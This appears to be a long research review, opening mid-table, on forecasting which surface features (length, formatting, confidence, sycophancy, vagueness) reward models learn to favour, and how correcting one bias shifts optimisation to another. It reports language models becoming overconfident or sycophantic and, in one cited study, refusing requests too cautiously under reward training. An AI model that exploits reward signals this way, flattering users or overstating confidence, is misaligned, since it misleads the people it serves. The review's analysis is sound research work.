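| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and did no harm on multiple-choice questions, but the model became worse at answering in its own words. It also became slightly more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only response length and multiple-choice performance would have missed these changes. Training without the penalty produced none of them, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them. The size of the accuracy loss is less certain, since the 95% interval for the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

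Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length shifts optimisation from length to confidence, which they call reward bias substitution. In their account, the penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes up words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher and mark down correct answers that hedge.

The results are better evidence that calibration worsened than that this explanation is correct. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only 4. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored the more confident responses higher during this training, although they suggest a way to do so. They also tried only one combination of language model, reward model and set of prompts.

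### Could a ranking of cues have named the replacement?

In the experiments on coloured shapes, ranking features by parameter count correctly predicted what would replace colour. New networks trained without the colour cue relied on size, the next feature in the ranking. In the length-penalty experiment, however, the reward model stayed frozen, and ease of learning could no longer affect which features it rewarded. Only the language model changed, so the replacement for length depended on what else changes in its writing when it writes less.

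The formal analysis by Lamparth and colleagues makes this precise for a simple case, in which features follow bell curves in the starting model's responses and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If $\Sigma_{j1}$ is the covariance between feature $j$ and length, and the penalty takes $c$ off the weight on length, the average of feature $j$ changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{c\,\Sigma_{j1}}{\beta}$$

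This formula does not include the reward model's weight on feature $j$. If shorter responses from the starting model also tend to be more confident, a length penalty will raise confidence even if the reward model gives confidence no weight. With a correlation of −0.3 between length and confidence, for instance, a penalty that shortens responses by one standard deviation raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. Likewise, if longer responses from the starting model tend to be better, the penalty makes responses worse.

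This suggests making forecasts by sampling responses from the language model before training and seeing which features go along with shortness, instead of ranking cues. Data from Lamparth and colleagues allow a rough test. They analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and between posts. A forecaster might therefore have expected the length penalty to make the language model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In the experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly. The comparison is loose, because the experiment measured sycophancy by how often the model gave up an answer when the user questioned it, and the model being trained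 was not one of the eight.

A forecaster working from a list of the reward model's known weaknesses would not have singled out confidence either. Wang and colleagues (2026) had audited the same Skywork reward model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong language model, acting as judge, disliked. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The audit did not measure expressed confidence. Other work had reported that reward models favour overconfident answers, so a well-read forecaster could have shortlisted confidence, but only alongside sycophancy, formatting and several other features.

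The replacement also differs between experiments. Miao and colleagues (2025), as Lamparth and colleagues report, applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models with a different reward model, and the remaining problem was that the models refused requests too cautiously. That is close to the opposite of overconfidence. (Miao's group showed it with examples and did not compare its frequency with that in models trained without the penalty.)

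Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the score uses the true quality of every response. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses, but different starting language models. In one case quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes, while in another quality falls and a second unwanted feature shifts. A ranking of cues that ignores the language model would be identical in all four cases, so it could not predict the outcome correctly in each. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

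Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise several shortcuts together during training, including length, tone and sycophancy, to try to keep the reward model from replacing one with another. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. Their method can cover only the features someone has thought to list, so confidence would have to be listed before anyone had seen it replace length.

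The proof still allows one method for a forecaster with access to the starting language model. If the test responses come from that model, the forecaster can weight each response according to its corrected reward, using the formula for $\pi^*$, and estimate before any training how confidence or quality will change. The estimate is useful only while the trained model stays close to the starting one, because otherwise hardly any of the sampled responses resemble what the trained model will write.

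## Can a feature's ease be measured before training and used to forecast reliance?

Before reward training begins, a developer can measure how easily a language model picks up a feature such as length, usually by training a probe, or small classifier, on the model's internal activity. This avoids the circularity of calling a cue salient because the model came to rely on it. The main experiments on whether the measurement can forecast reliance used small models and simple features.

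### Counting bits instead of errors

A probe's accuracy, the obvious way to score it, can mislead. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. They compared this with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise. On the model's lowest layer, the probe was right 93.7% of the time for real parts of speech and 96.3% for random tags, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encoded the random tags better.

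Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort the probe needed. To include that effort, Voita and Titov measure the description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the inputs. Marty and colleagues later did much the same.

They freeze the language model, so that only the probe learns, and divide the labelled examples into growing blocks. In their experiments the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the dataset and so on, roughly doubling each time. The sender transmits the first block without any help, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ classes. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far, move on to the next block, and continue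 until they reach the end. The total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of examples up to the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, $x$ is the language model's activity, $y$ is the labels, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

A dataset might have 1,000 examples with two classes, split into blocks that end at 10, 100 and 1,000. The first 10 labels take 10 bits to encode. For an easy feature, a probe trained on those 10 examples might give each correct label a probability of 0.9, so the next 90 labels take 14 bits. After training on 100 examples, the probe might reach 0.99, so the last 900 labels take 13 bits, for a total of 37. For a hard feature, the probe might still be at chance after 10 examples and reach only 0.8 after 100, for a total of 390 bits.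 Both probes could be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 examples.

A feature with a shorter description is more extractable. On ELMo's lowest layer, as expected, the real parts of speech took fewer bits to describe (173,000) than the random tags (302,000).

### Extractability and counterexamples

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used description length to address a puzzle about BERT, a 2018 language model. After being fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, BERT would label "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's activity with over 90% accuracy, so the model evidently encoded this more useful feature but relied on word overlap instead.

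The hypothesis was that two quantities together predict whether a fine-tuned model uses the intended feature, called the target. The first is the target's extractability relative to the spurious feature, measured as the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's, $L_s/L_t$. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. The second is the evidence against the spurious feature, measured as the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target.

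They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors even though only 200 of the 200,000 sequences (0.1%) were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the training data.

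In the main experiment, models classified English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The 20 datasets were built from three rules of grammar and several spurious features, including particular words, verb tense and sentence length. Each began with 2,000 examples in which the grammatical and spurious features were either both present or both absent. Lovering and colleagues then added counterexamples, at rates from 0.1% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score on the test set, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, rose above 0.99.

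The first column below gives correlations between the ratio $L_s/L_t$ and that rate. These should be negative, because an easier target should need fewer counterexamples. The second column, from a separate summary by Lovering and colleagues, gives correlations between the ratio and the average test score across all the rates. These should be positive.

| Model | Correlation with counterexamples needed | Correlation with average test score |
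|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The ratio usually predicted the results better than either feature's description length alone. When the target was easier than the spurious feature, models often used the target even without counterexamples. The LSTM's results are hard to interpret because it could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even in isolation.

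Predictivity can't explain these correlations, because at any given rate of counterexamples the spurious feature is equally reliable in all 20 datasets. A forecast based only on counts of examples would therefore be the same for each dataset. Extractability, the measure of ease, improved on that forecast.

But the correlations are less surprising given how Lovering and colleagues measured ease. Unlike Voita and Titov, who froze the model, they trained the whole network to detect each feature, which is close to training an animal on each cue alone. Because sentences with the target but not the spurious feature were hard to write, they measured the target's description length by training the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. The model must later learn this same distinction from the counterexamples, so one that learns it quickly in the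 first test will naturally need fewer counterexamples in the second.

Description length can also overstate a feature's difficulty when a probe overfits. Some of the number sequences took more bits than guessing would have, because probes trained on the tiny early blocks made confident mistakes. Encoding a label takes 1 bit when guessing between two classes, but 6.6 bits when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.01.

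Lovering and colleagues add that they did not show that extractability causes reliance. They suggest first training a model on another task that makes the target easier to extract, then checking whether the model relies on the target more.

### The same idea in reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis on a small GPT-2 model that continued the openings of film reviews. A separate sentiment classifier scored the model's text. More positive text earned more reward if the prompt contained the target feature, and more negative text did if it didn't. The features were mostly short phrases or symbols at the start of the prompt.

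In three of the six sentiment tasks, the target was harder to extract than the spurious feature:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits, spurious | Bits, target | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |

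The last column gives the share of counterexamples at which the model earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. In a training set of 24,576 prompts, those shares are about 12,300, 1,230 and 250 prompts. In the other three tasks, the ratio was above 1, and the model earned high reward on such prompts with any share of counterexamples, including none.

The three rows are in the order the hypothesis predicts, but they are weaker evidence than they look. When half the prompts are counterexamples, another quarter contain neither feature, so negative text is correct for three quarters of all prompts. With this mix, in the task with the spaces, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to write negative text every time. If so, it did well on the counterexamples without counting spaces, and 50% is not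 really the share of counterexamples it needs to learn the target.

The other two ratios are too close together to rank with confidence. Each has a standard deviation of 0.05 across five runs of the probe, so the gap of 0.08 could easily be noise, even though the shares of counterexamples differ fivefold. A curve fitted through these three points would not be a reliable guide to how many counterexamples to collect.

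The better evidence comes from training without counterexamples, when both features predicted the reward perfectly. Cruz and colleagues then tested the model on prompts that contained only one feature. Its average reward rose with the ratio, so it was more likely to have used the target when the target was easier to extract. They found the same pattern in a second set of tasks about toxic text and with a larger GPT-2 model, though they reused the small model's description lengths for the larger one.

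Counterexamples didn't always teach the model to use the target. In most of the tasks, adding them did not reliably improve its reward on prompts with the target alone, which never appeared in training. Cruz and colleagues think the model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt it had seen.

They also discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, which they consider normal practice, and they tested only one pair of features at a time. Most important for our purposes, they studied the language model being trained, not the evaluator. The reward was correct by design, and they tested whether the language model would learn the wrong thing from it. With a reward model, we want to know which mistakes get into the reward itself. The grammar experiments are closer to that, since a reward model also learns from labelled examples.

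### Why these rates don't apply to preference data

If counterexamples in 5% of the training data can be enough to defeat a shortcut, it is odd that reward models learned to favour length. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT data, the longer answer was not preferred in about 44% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores still followed length closely.

This is probably because the grammar and review experiments always included a target feature that predicted the label perfectly. Once the model found it, the shortcut added no predictive information. WebGPT evidently has no perfect predictor that a network can easily find, since the reward model trained on it often misjudged new pairs. When every available feature is imperfect, even an ideal learner may keep some weight on length, and more counterexamples reduce that weight without removing it.

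For real preferences, then, we need to forecast how strongly the evaluator will rely on length and how far that reliance will exceed what the labels justify, not just whether it will take the shortcut.

### Choosing a probe and a time to use it

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, object that probing results depend on the choice of probe. A linear probe can miss a feature that a slightly more complex one would find, and even a linear probe can overfit. Voita and Titov had reported that description length stayed stable across ten probe settings, but they varied only the size of small neural networks on one type of task.

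Immer and colleagues search over many probes for each representation, from linear probes to networks with two hidden layers. They keep the probe with the highest "evidence", meaning the probability it gives to the observed labels, averaged over its possible weights. Evidence is low if a probe is too simple to fit the labels or so flexible that it spreads probability over labels that never occurred. Across 28 tasks, random representations never beat pre-trained ones on this measure. For features of individual words, the best probe for a meaningful representation was usually not linear.

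A forecast of reliance could depend on the choice of probe, because changing the probe could change how features rank by ease. Suppose a linear probe can read length from a language model's activations, but reading politeness takes a probe with a hidden layer. Length would then look much easier than politeness with the linear probe, but the two might look about equally easy with the more flexible one.

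Immer and colleagues look for the best probe because they want to compare representations fairly. A forecaster should instead choose the probe that learns most like the future reward model. If the developer will freeze the language model and train only a new final layer, a linear probe is the right choice. If the developer will train the whole network, the probe should change the whole network too. By that standard, Lovering and colleagues were right not to freeze their models, even though this departed from the usual idea of probing.

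A forecast also depends on measuring the right model at the right time. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, report compression, the number of bits needed for guessing divided by the description length. Higher compression means that a feature is easier to extract. They measured nine sentence properties in BERT, both with random weights and after pre-training. Sentence length was the easiest to extract from the untrained network, with a compression of 3.0. After pre-training, its compression fell to 2.19 and it ranked fourth, while all the other properties had become easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen suggest using an untrained network to forecast what a trained one will learn, but that would have overrated length here.

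Measuring a feature's ease after fine-tuning is just as misleading. Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, both ordinarily and with eight versions of methods meant to stop it from relying on shared words. They then trained linear probes to detect whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. On one large dataset, compression, which is higher when a feature is easier to extract, was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 with the corrections. But the corrected models relied on the overlap less, scoring between 53% and 75% on test examples where it pointed to the wrong answer, compared with 39% for the ordinary model.

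The seven comparisons of this kind used different datasets and shortcuts. In six, the models that resisted a shortcut better also tended to encode it in a form that was easier to extract. In the seventh, the correlation was weakly negative. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual figures are uncertain. Strengthening the correction within a single method also made the overlap easier to extract.

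This doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning. But training can make a feature more accessible while making the model rely on it less, so we can't infer much from finding that length is accessible in finished reward models. Starting models may have the same problem. Some have already been through preference training, and an earlier attempt to control length could have made length easier to extract.

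### Starting from the preference data

A forecaster could also search the training data for features that predict the label, without choosing them in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program runs every pattern over the dataset, keeps those statistically associated with a label, and checks that the association also holds in a second part of the data.

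They ran this search on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses that developers use to test reward models, without examining a reward model. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest patterns did not depend on particular words, and most of the signal came from length and formatting. Rejected responses tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, so a reward model trained on that part alone would probably learn to favour shorter, plainer responses. Apologetic refusals were a very strong signal in the safety questions, and Markdown headings were a signal in the factual questions. For instructions with precise requirements, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

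The search therefore identified length without anyone specifying it in advance. It also showed whether the preferred answers tended to be longer or shorter, which a measure of ease can't show. But the search covers only patterns that someone can write as a simple rule. Tone that depends on context would be hard to catch, as would an assumption shared by all the preferred answers.

A trained model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on ordinary text classifiers by having a language model remove a pattern from a text while keeping its meaning, then measuring how much the classifier's prediction changed. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. Of ten patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10, meaning that the odds of the associated label were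 ten times as high when the pattern was present, although BERT relied on much less predictive patterns.

BERT relied on none of the 13 strongly predictive patterns that could be tested on film reviews. Most of these patterns were opinion words, which are closer to the meaning of the label than to a shortcut. The result comes from one model and one random seed.

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same examples, so the patterns were equally predictive for both, yet three patterns affected only BERT. If extractability explains this, those three should take relatively more bits to extract from pre-trained RoBERTa than from pre-trained BERT. Measuring this would take little work and would test the hypothesis on features that nobody chose to favor it.

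### Starting from early training

Perhaps a developer could train a reward model briefly and see which shortcuts it has begun to use. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although the work was meant to correct reward models, not to forecast their biases.

For each training pair, they rewrote the preferred response using simple rules that removed formatting, repetition, excess length or an overconfident tone while keeping the content. They then measured how much this changed the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. A large change suggests that the reward model had relied on surface features to get that pair right. They gave such pairs less weight in training, as little as a tenth of the normal amount.

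They trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and varied when they calculated these sensitivity scores. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can tell good content from good style.

| When the sensitivity scores were calculated | All pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
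| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% | 50.0% |

Using scores computed before training produced a worse reward model than using no scores. Liu and colleagues explain that at that point the model has not formed the preferences that would reveal a shortcut, so the early scores penalise good examples and miss bad ones.

The pre-training scores measured how much a reward model that had learned nothing about preferences happened to react to an edit, which is different from extractability. A feature could have no effect on the model's score at that point and still be the easiest one for it to learn. The result is therefore weaker evidence against forecasting than it first appears. A probe would reveal how easy the feature is to learn, because the probe has to learn it.

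The warm-up result is more worrying because it came after the first 5% of training, when the model had begun to learn preferences, and the scores still did more harm than good. If reliance on surface features changes that much during training, an early measurement won't predict the final reliance well. Similarly, in the calculations for animals, a strong but unreliable cue started far ahead and then lost its lead.

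These scores are also for individual pairs, but a developer wants to know about features. The early scores might have been wrong about particular pairs and still have correctly ranked length above tone. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error, so it isn't clear how much of the smaller gaps is noise.

### How to test a forecast on a real reward model

None of these studies predicted, before training a reward model on real preferences, which features it would rely on. A proper test would require writing down a forecast for several features, then training the reward model and comparing its reliance on them with the forecast.

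The forecaster would start with perhaps ten features, such as length, headings, lists, politeness, stated confidence and apologetic refusals. An automated search should supply some of them, because a person would probably miss the strange ones. It would also help to plant an artificial feature, such as a fixed closing phrase added to the preferred response in 60% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 40%, because its predictivity would be known exactly.

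The first baseline to beat uses predictivity alone, with a simple regression that predicts the preferred response from the ten features. Length and headings often occur together, so counting pairs for one feature at a time would credit both for the same pairs. The regression should also treat different kinds of prompts separately, in case length helps on some and hurts on others. The second baseline is what anyone who has read the earlier studies would guess, with length first and formatting next.

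To measure ease, the forecaster takes a fresh copy of the starting language model for each feature and relabels the response pairs by which response has more of that feature. The copy learns these labels with the same loss and settings as the future reward model, and the forecaster adds up the bits needed to encode the labels, block by block. With 8,000 pairs, guessing would take 8,000 bits. The forecaster has to choose pairs in which the features are uncorrelated, because otherwise a copy meant to learn confidence might learn length instead. Marty and colleagues used a similar method on images, shuffling every feature but one, and their forecasts were good.

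A simple way to combine the two measurements is

$$\hat r_j = w_j\left(a + b\,\log\frac{N}{L_j}\right)$$

where $\hat r_j$ is the predicted reliance on feature $j$, $w_j$ is its weight in the regression, $L_j$ is its description length and $N$ is the cost of guessing. If a feature has no weight in the regression, the formula predicts no reliance on it, however easy it is. That fits what Singhal and colleagues found on two of their three datasets, where the preference for length largely disappeared once they had balanced the pairs. If $b$ is zero, ease adds nothing.

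For example, say length takes 900 bits and confidence takes 4,000, and the two have the same weight in the regression. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the formula predicts about 1.5 times as much reliance on length as on confidence. To avoid circularity, the forecaster would have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from reward models trained on other datasets.

The developer then trains the reward model with several random seeds and measures its reliance on each feature by editing responses. Each edit should change one feature by a standard amount without changing the response's quality, and people should check that it does. For length, the edits should include both padding and trimming, since a reward model might react to only one of them.

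Testing one reward model wouldn't settle much. With only ten features, the rank correlation between forecast and result has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the forecast also has to beat the regression, which may do quite well by itself. The most informative comparison would train reward models from several different language models on the same preference data. Because the regression makes the same prediction for all of them, only a measure taken from the language models themselves could explain why one reward model relies on headings more than another.

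The developer could also test whether ease causes reliance, along the lines Lovering and colleagues suggested. One copy of the language model first learns to detect headings in text where they have nothing to do with quality, while another copy trains for the same time on an unrelated task. The developer then trains both as reward models on the same preference pairs. If the first relies on headings more, making a feature easier to extract was enough to increase reliance on it. If both rely on headings equally, and the probe shows that headings had become easier for the first to extract, then extractability is at best a sign of something else that determines what reward models learn.

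## Do the forecasts hold for features other than length?

Because researchers already knew that reward models favoured length, a better test would cover several features at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). We can only score forecasts against their results in retrospect, because they weren't testing forecasts, and hindsight makes it easier than it should be to find a match.

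### Rewriting a response twice

Responses with lists differ from those without them in many other ways, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the list. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to have more of one feature, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should appear in both.

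They made 100 pairs for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as whether modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a broad answer is clearly worse.

Four reward models scored the pairs, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3. All were trained on Skywork, a set of about 80,000 preference pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority judgement was used. For vagueness, the three judges were co-authors on the paper, because the questions needed expertise. They knew what the experiment was about, so their judgements are weaker evidence than the others.

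| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Models and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | About 15% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Less than for jargon or vagueness |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | About 41% |

The reward models evidently did no better than chance at predicting which technical answers people would like. The models chose jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%, so if their choices were unrelated, the two would disagree about 48.5% of the time. The low disagreement over structure is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who independently pick the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

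The human judges also disagreed with each other about length. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three judges agreed on only about one pair in six, compared with more than half of pairs for vagueness. So some of the disagreement between models and people about length is probably noise in the human votes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with the choices made by people and by a strong reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. For length alone, it was +0.67 and −0.09. These figures are hard to reconcile with the percentages. If one response had the feature and the other lacked it, with the order balanced, choosing the response with the feature 60.1% of the time would give a correlation of about 0.2, and people's 33.7% would give about −0.33. The difference may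 arise because the correlations use the amount of extra length and perhaps only one of the reward models. The scoring below uses the percentages because they are easier to interpret.

But the percentages don't measure how much each feature changes the score. If two responses are identical except that one has a list, a reward model that adds 0.01 points for the list will choose it every time, and so will a model that adds 5 points. Structure's 89.5% therefore doesn't establish that the models relied more on structure than on length. It may only mean that the edits for structure were cleaner.

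### Scoring three forecasts

A forecaster could have tried to predict these results from at least three hypotheses about which features reward models favour. The first is that they favour features that a simple rule can detect in the text (surface simplicity). The second is that they favour features that the preferred responses in the training data tend to have (data skew). The third is that they favour features that the pre-trained language model already represents.

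There are measurements only for the second. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response was structured, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't give equivalent percentages for the other features, but they write that the correlations for length, vagueness and sycophancy were much the same in the training data as in people's choices on the rewritten pairs. For length that means a correlation near −0.09, so the data seem not to have favoured longer responses overall, though a skew could still be hidden within particular kinds of question.

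The other two columns are guesses, because nobody measured how extractable these features were from Gemma 2 or Llama 3 before reward training. A forecast counts as correct here if it predicted whether the reward models chose the feature more than half the time or clearly more often than people did.

| Feature | Simple to detect in the text? | Favoured in the training data? | Represented in the pre-trained model? | Favoured by the reward models? |
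|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Yes (judgement) | Yes, 65.5% (measured) | Yes (judgement) | Yes |
| Length | Yes (judgement) | No (judgement) | Yes (judgement) | Yes |
| Jargon | Partly (judgement) | Slightly, 54.4% (measured) | Yes (judgement) | Yes, compared with people |
| Vagueness | No (judgement) | No (judgement) | Yes (judgement) | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Partly (judgement) | No (judgement) | Yes (judgement) | No |
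| Correct | 2, with 2 undecided | 3 | 4 | |

The third forecast has the highest score, four out of five, but the score says little about its merit because a large language model probably represents all five features to some degree. The forecast is therefore "yes" every time, and simply assuming that reward models favour every feature would score the same. To be informative, the forecast would need actual description lengths that rank the features.

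Structure doesn't help us choose between the forecasts. Lists are easy to detect and the annotators liked them, so all three forecasts are right. It isn't clear that structure is a shortcut here, because people liked the lists in the rewritten pairs about as much as the models did. If we rank features by how far a reward model's preference exceeds what people want, structure drops from first place to nearly last, and a forecast based on data skew looks much worse.

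Length is more informative because it's easy to detect, yet the training data apparently didn't favour it. This supports simplicity over skew in the training data as the explanation. Jargon is at most weak evidence for skew, since a preference of 54.4% is close to an even split.

### Is vagueness really what the models liked?

The vagueness result is the hardest to explain by surface simplicity, because no simple rule detects vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues could measure length by counting, but they needed a language model to label vague responses. Yet the reward models scored the vague answer higher about as often as they scored the longer answer higher.

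However, the models' preference for structure could explain some of their preference for vagueness. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is ordinary prose, whereas the vague one is a bulleted list with a short heading for each point. That format suits their instructions, which asked GPT-4o to touch briefly on a wide range of aspects. If most of the 100 pairs look like the example, the preference for vagueness would be evidence for surface simplicity rather than against it. Counting the lists in those pairs would show whether they do.

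(There is also some doubt about the structure pairs. The prompt printed for their second rewrite asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language, not lists. It's nearly the same as the prompt for sycophancy, so this is presumably a printing error.)

Another experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues gives evidence on whether the models could detect vagueness. They took training pairs in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o write a vague version of the rejected response, and trained the reward models to prefer the original preferred response over this vague version. After 1,000 such pairs, the models chose vague responses about 30 percentage points less often (95% interval 17 to 43). The same number of pairs targeting length reduced the preference for longer responses by 15 points (95% interval 1 to 30).

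The reward models learned to avoid vagueness quickly, which suggests that the pre-trained models already had a usable representation of it, even though nobody could write a rule for detecting it. This is the best evidence for the third forecast in these results. The caveat about lists also applies here, because the same prompt produced the vague responses for both training and testing.

### Which preferences persist in newer reward models

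*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five reward models as in the table of length corrections. Four are recent models at or near the top of the standard rankings, and the fifth is the OpenAssistant model from 2023.

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An evaluator unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The 2023 model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several of the newer models preferred it less often.

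According to Fein and colleagues, developers selected the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long responses, and apparently overcorrected. A measure of how easily a network detects length could not have predicted this reversal. Some evaluators reward even near-empty answers, and a forecaster who expected evaluators to favour longer responses would probably not have thought to check for this.

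Expressed uncertainty fits the simplicity forecast better. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers, and a fixed phrase like this is one of the easiest features of text to detect. All five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

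Other ways of expressing uncertainty may have the opposite effect. *RewardExplainer* (2026) analysed 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and listed quantified uncertainty among six features that may raise the model's scores without improving the answer. The others included redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. A single forecast for "uncertainty" would be wrong about one of the two kinds.

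Sycophancy has the same problem. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models favoured agreeable language slightly less than people did. Fein and colleagues instead had the user's message suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, and the models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. So the "No" for sycophancy in the scoring table applies only to agreeable language, not to accepting a user's mistake.

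The skew forecast might have worked for that second kind, at least on other data. In 2023, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reported that, in preference data released by Anthropic, whether a response matched the user's beliefs was highly predictive of which response people chose. Someone who counted how often people chose the matching response could have expected, before any training, that an evaluator would learn to favor agreement.

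Fein and colleagues also measured how typical each response was of a particular language model, compared with other language models, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. Nobody would list this feature as a simple rule, since a person would struggle to say what makes a response sound like Qwen. But the probability of a text must be among the easiest things for a network that began as a language model to represent, because it was originally trained to predict text.

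Finally, they tried to remove each preference with the method used on the length direction. This worked reasonably well for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list of options. It failed for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, and they describe sensitivity to style as similarly resistant. They call the first group low-complexity biases and the second high-complexity. They assign these labels mostly by how a finished reward model responds to the correction, so the labels are not forecasts. Both groups persist in recent models, so complexity in this sense doesn't stop a preference from forming.

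Three of the five reward models share a training pipeline and differ in the language model they started from. Their rates of agreement with a wrong suggestion were 43% for the smallest Qwen model, 24% for a larger Qwen model and 31% for a Llama model about the same size as the larger Qwen. A forecast based only on the preference data would be the same for all three.

### Love, freedom and the base model

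The most direct evidence that the starting model matters comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That is about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma 2 scored variants of "love" highest, and the one built on Llama 3 scored "freedom" highest.

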